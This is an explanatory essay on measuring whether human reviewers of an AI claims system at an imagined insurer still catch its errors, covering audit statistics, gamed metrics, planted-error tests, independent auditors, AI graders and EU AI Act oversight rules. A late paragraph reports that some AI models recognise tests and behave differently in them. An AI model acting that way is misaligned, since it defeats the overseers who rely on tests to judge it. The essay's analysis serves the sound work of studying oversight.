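Requiring audits to find no errors can keep human review going after it has stopped being useful. Reviewer A adds more errors than she removes once the AI's error rate falls below about 1.1%, and 273 audits without an error would establish that it had. But if an update cut the error rate to 0.5%, the system would pass that test only about a quarter of the time. A plan of 1,000 audits that allows up to five errors supports the same conclusion, and the system would pass it about 62% of the time. The extra 727 audits would take over 360 hours at half an hour each.

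For rare disasters, the number of audits needed becomes impractical. To show that the system pays a multimillion-pound fraud no more than once in 100,000 claims, the insurer would need 300,000 clean audits, or about 88 years' work for one person. It handles only 250,000 claims a year, so even auditing every claim for a year and finding no such fraud would not be enough. By the time it had enough cases, the model, the staff and the types of fraud would all have changed.

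Planted errors measure only how often reviewers would miss a disaster that reached them. If reviewers catch all 60 planted frauds of this size, their miss rate is probably below 5%. At 2.5 real attempts a year, a 5% miss rate would still let one fraud succeed every eight years on average. The estimate holds only if real fraudsters use methods the tester thought of.

A long quiet period encourages people to trust the system more. Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" to mean the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should, and suggest that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The insurer would do better to limit the damage from an error that nobody catches. It could require two people to approve any payment over £50,000 and hold the money for a week. This delays large payments to honest customers, but it works even if nobody knows the true error rate.

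### When a metric becomes a target

Once people's pay or reputation depends on a number, they have a reason to improve the number by any available means. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose the insurer worries that its reviewers approve too much and orders each to reverse at least 3% of recommendations. Reviewer B can comply by reversing a few more files at random. After the update that cuts the AI's error rate to 0.5%, A would reverse only about 14 recommendations in 1,000, so she would have to reverse 16 more, nearly all of them correct. The insurer can avoid this by setting no target for the override rate and having an assessor check samples of both reversals and approvals. Checking takes about half an hour per claim, while the override rate takes no extra work, which is probably why managers prefer it.

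Targets for speed cause the opposite problem. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records with welfare claims and sent people notices of supposed debts. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Lijo describes the incentive with two imaginary analysts who receive the same AI draft. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. A manager who measures only time will prefer the other, who reads it, likes it and finishes in six.

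Lijo's remedy is to report time and missed errors together, along with the price at which they balance:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per case ÷ extra errors missed per case

Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 90% of errors in a three-minute check and 40% in a 43-second one. The short check saves 137 seconds per claim but, if 2% of recommendations are wrong, lets through one more error per 100 claims. It therefore saves staff time only if the insurer can correct an error in less than 228 minutes. The calculation leaves out false alarms and the hardship of a family whose valid claim the insurer refused. It also requires an independent audit of the finished work, which is the expensive part.

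Teams can game tests that use planted errors, too. A leader who writes the tests for her own team can raise its score by making the errors obvious. To prevent this, someone outside the team should write the tests and set the mix of easy and hard errors in advance. If each file takes two hours to build and check, 138 files take 276 hours. The insurer can't reuse the files for long, because reviewers talk to one another.

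A less obvious distortion arises when reviewers must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for approving it, which makes approval the easier choice. The Polish job centres worked this way, and the EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes to the computer's profiles. The same paper mentions that operators may have to explain a rejection but doesn't warn of this effect.

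Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI should justify them in their own words. If this took the insurer's reviewers a minute for each approval, it would add more than 16 hours of work a day to an office that has 12 hours available. Asking for reasons in a random 5% of approvals would take about 49 minutes a day, but reviewers would then spend an average of three seconds justifying an approval and a full minute justifying a reversal, so most of the imbalance would remain. A better method, which the EDPS also mentions for work that isn't urgent, is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's, so that they have nothing to reject. But each claim needs a full check, so the insurer could do this for at most 240 claims a day.

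### What hidden tests do to staff

The EDPS recommends planted items like those airport screeners see, but doesn't discuss the tests' possible downsides for staff. Reviewers may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. They may also look for signs of a test instead of signs of fraud, or reverse doubtful recommendations to be safe, which would hurt customers with valid claims. If the insurer uses the results to dismiss people, reviewers have a strong reason to warn each other about planted files.

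Reviewers should know about the tests in any case, and telling them what the tests are for and who sees the results should reduce these problems. The insurer could use individual results only for training, except for someone like B whose score leaves no reasonable doubt. Managers would lose a convenient way to rank people, but the restriction fits the EDPS's advice on accidents. When a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures gave so little guidance before anyone blames the controller.

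### Who should measure

The operator, here the insurer, has the best access because it knows the workload, can insert files into the queue and can see what happens to them. But the manager who runs the tests may lose her bonus if the results are bad. The AI system's vendor knows the system's typical mistakes from many customers. It could benefit from either good or bad results, since careful reviewers make its product look safe and careless ones help it sell an automated check.

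An outside auditor has less to gain from a particular result, and the EDPS says human oversight needs regular external audits to be effective. It wants auditors to examine how far staff depend on the system, when they see its output, whether they have enough time and whether their employer encourages them to disagree. It also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, which includes fixed terms or rotation for people in supervisory roles, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they supervise. The drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn how the claims office works.

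An auditor has limited independence if the insurer chooses them, pays their fee and decides which files to hand over. Even a capable auditor can then miss the worst month. Publication doesn't solve this. Chan and colleagues point out that organisations with strong detection rates may share them selectively, and suggest that AI companies give some sensitive figures only to auditors or governments, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. Confidential reporting may produce franker answers, but customers can't check them.

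The insurer could divide the work so that nobody grades their own. The vendor would list the system's known weaknesses, the auditor would choose the test files and keep the pass mark, and the insurer's staff would insert the files without knowing the answers. For a small office, this arrangement may cost more than the errors it prevents, and an occasional outside check of the operator's own tests may have to suffice.

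A second AI system could judge thousands of cases for little money, but it may make the same mistakes as the AI it grades, especially if the two were trained on similar data. Suppose the insurer's AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the grader detects ten of them but makes the same mistake on the other ten. Reviewers catch all ten errors that the grader detects and four of the ten it misses. Their true detection rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, but the rate calculated from the grader's judgements is 100%, and the four extra catches are counted as false alarms. If the insurer trains its reviewers to agree with the grader, they will learn to approve the errors that only people were catching.

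A grader that uses a different vendor's model may share fewer errors with the AI, but the insurer would have to test this. People should check a random sample of cases in which the AI and the grader agree, because shared errors can only occur in those cases. In this example, about one agreed case in 100 is wrong, so an assessor who checks 300 can expect to find about three errors and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planted errors avoid the problem because the insurer already knows the right answer.

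Chan and colleagues note that some AI models recognise tests and behave differently in them. A test may therefore make a system look safer than it is in use. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that good behaviour under one form of monitoring may not carry over to another.

### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Langer and colleagues summarise Article 26 as requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

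These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The invented insurer may never be subject to them, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention storm damage claims.

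Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. The article contains no other numbers. It doesn't specify what share of wrong matches those people must catch, or how a provider should show that oversight works.

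Technical standards could fill this gap. The European standards bodies have drafted one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which the German institute DIN published on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists sections on testing for automation bias, the time available to react, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. The headings do not show whether any section sets a numerical threshold, and the text may still change. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is guidance, so organisations can follow it without having to meet a particular score.

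The EDPS paper sets no numerical test either. It disclaims any legal interpretation and calls for standardised metrics to assess how well human oversight works. Until a standard provides those metrics, an organisation that requires its reviewers to catch 80% of planted errors has to justify that figure based on the harm that missing the other 20% could cause.
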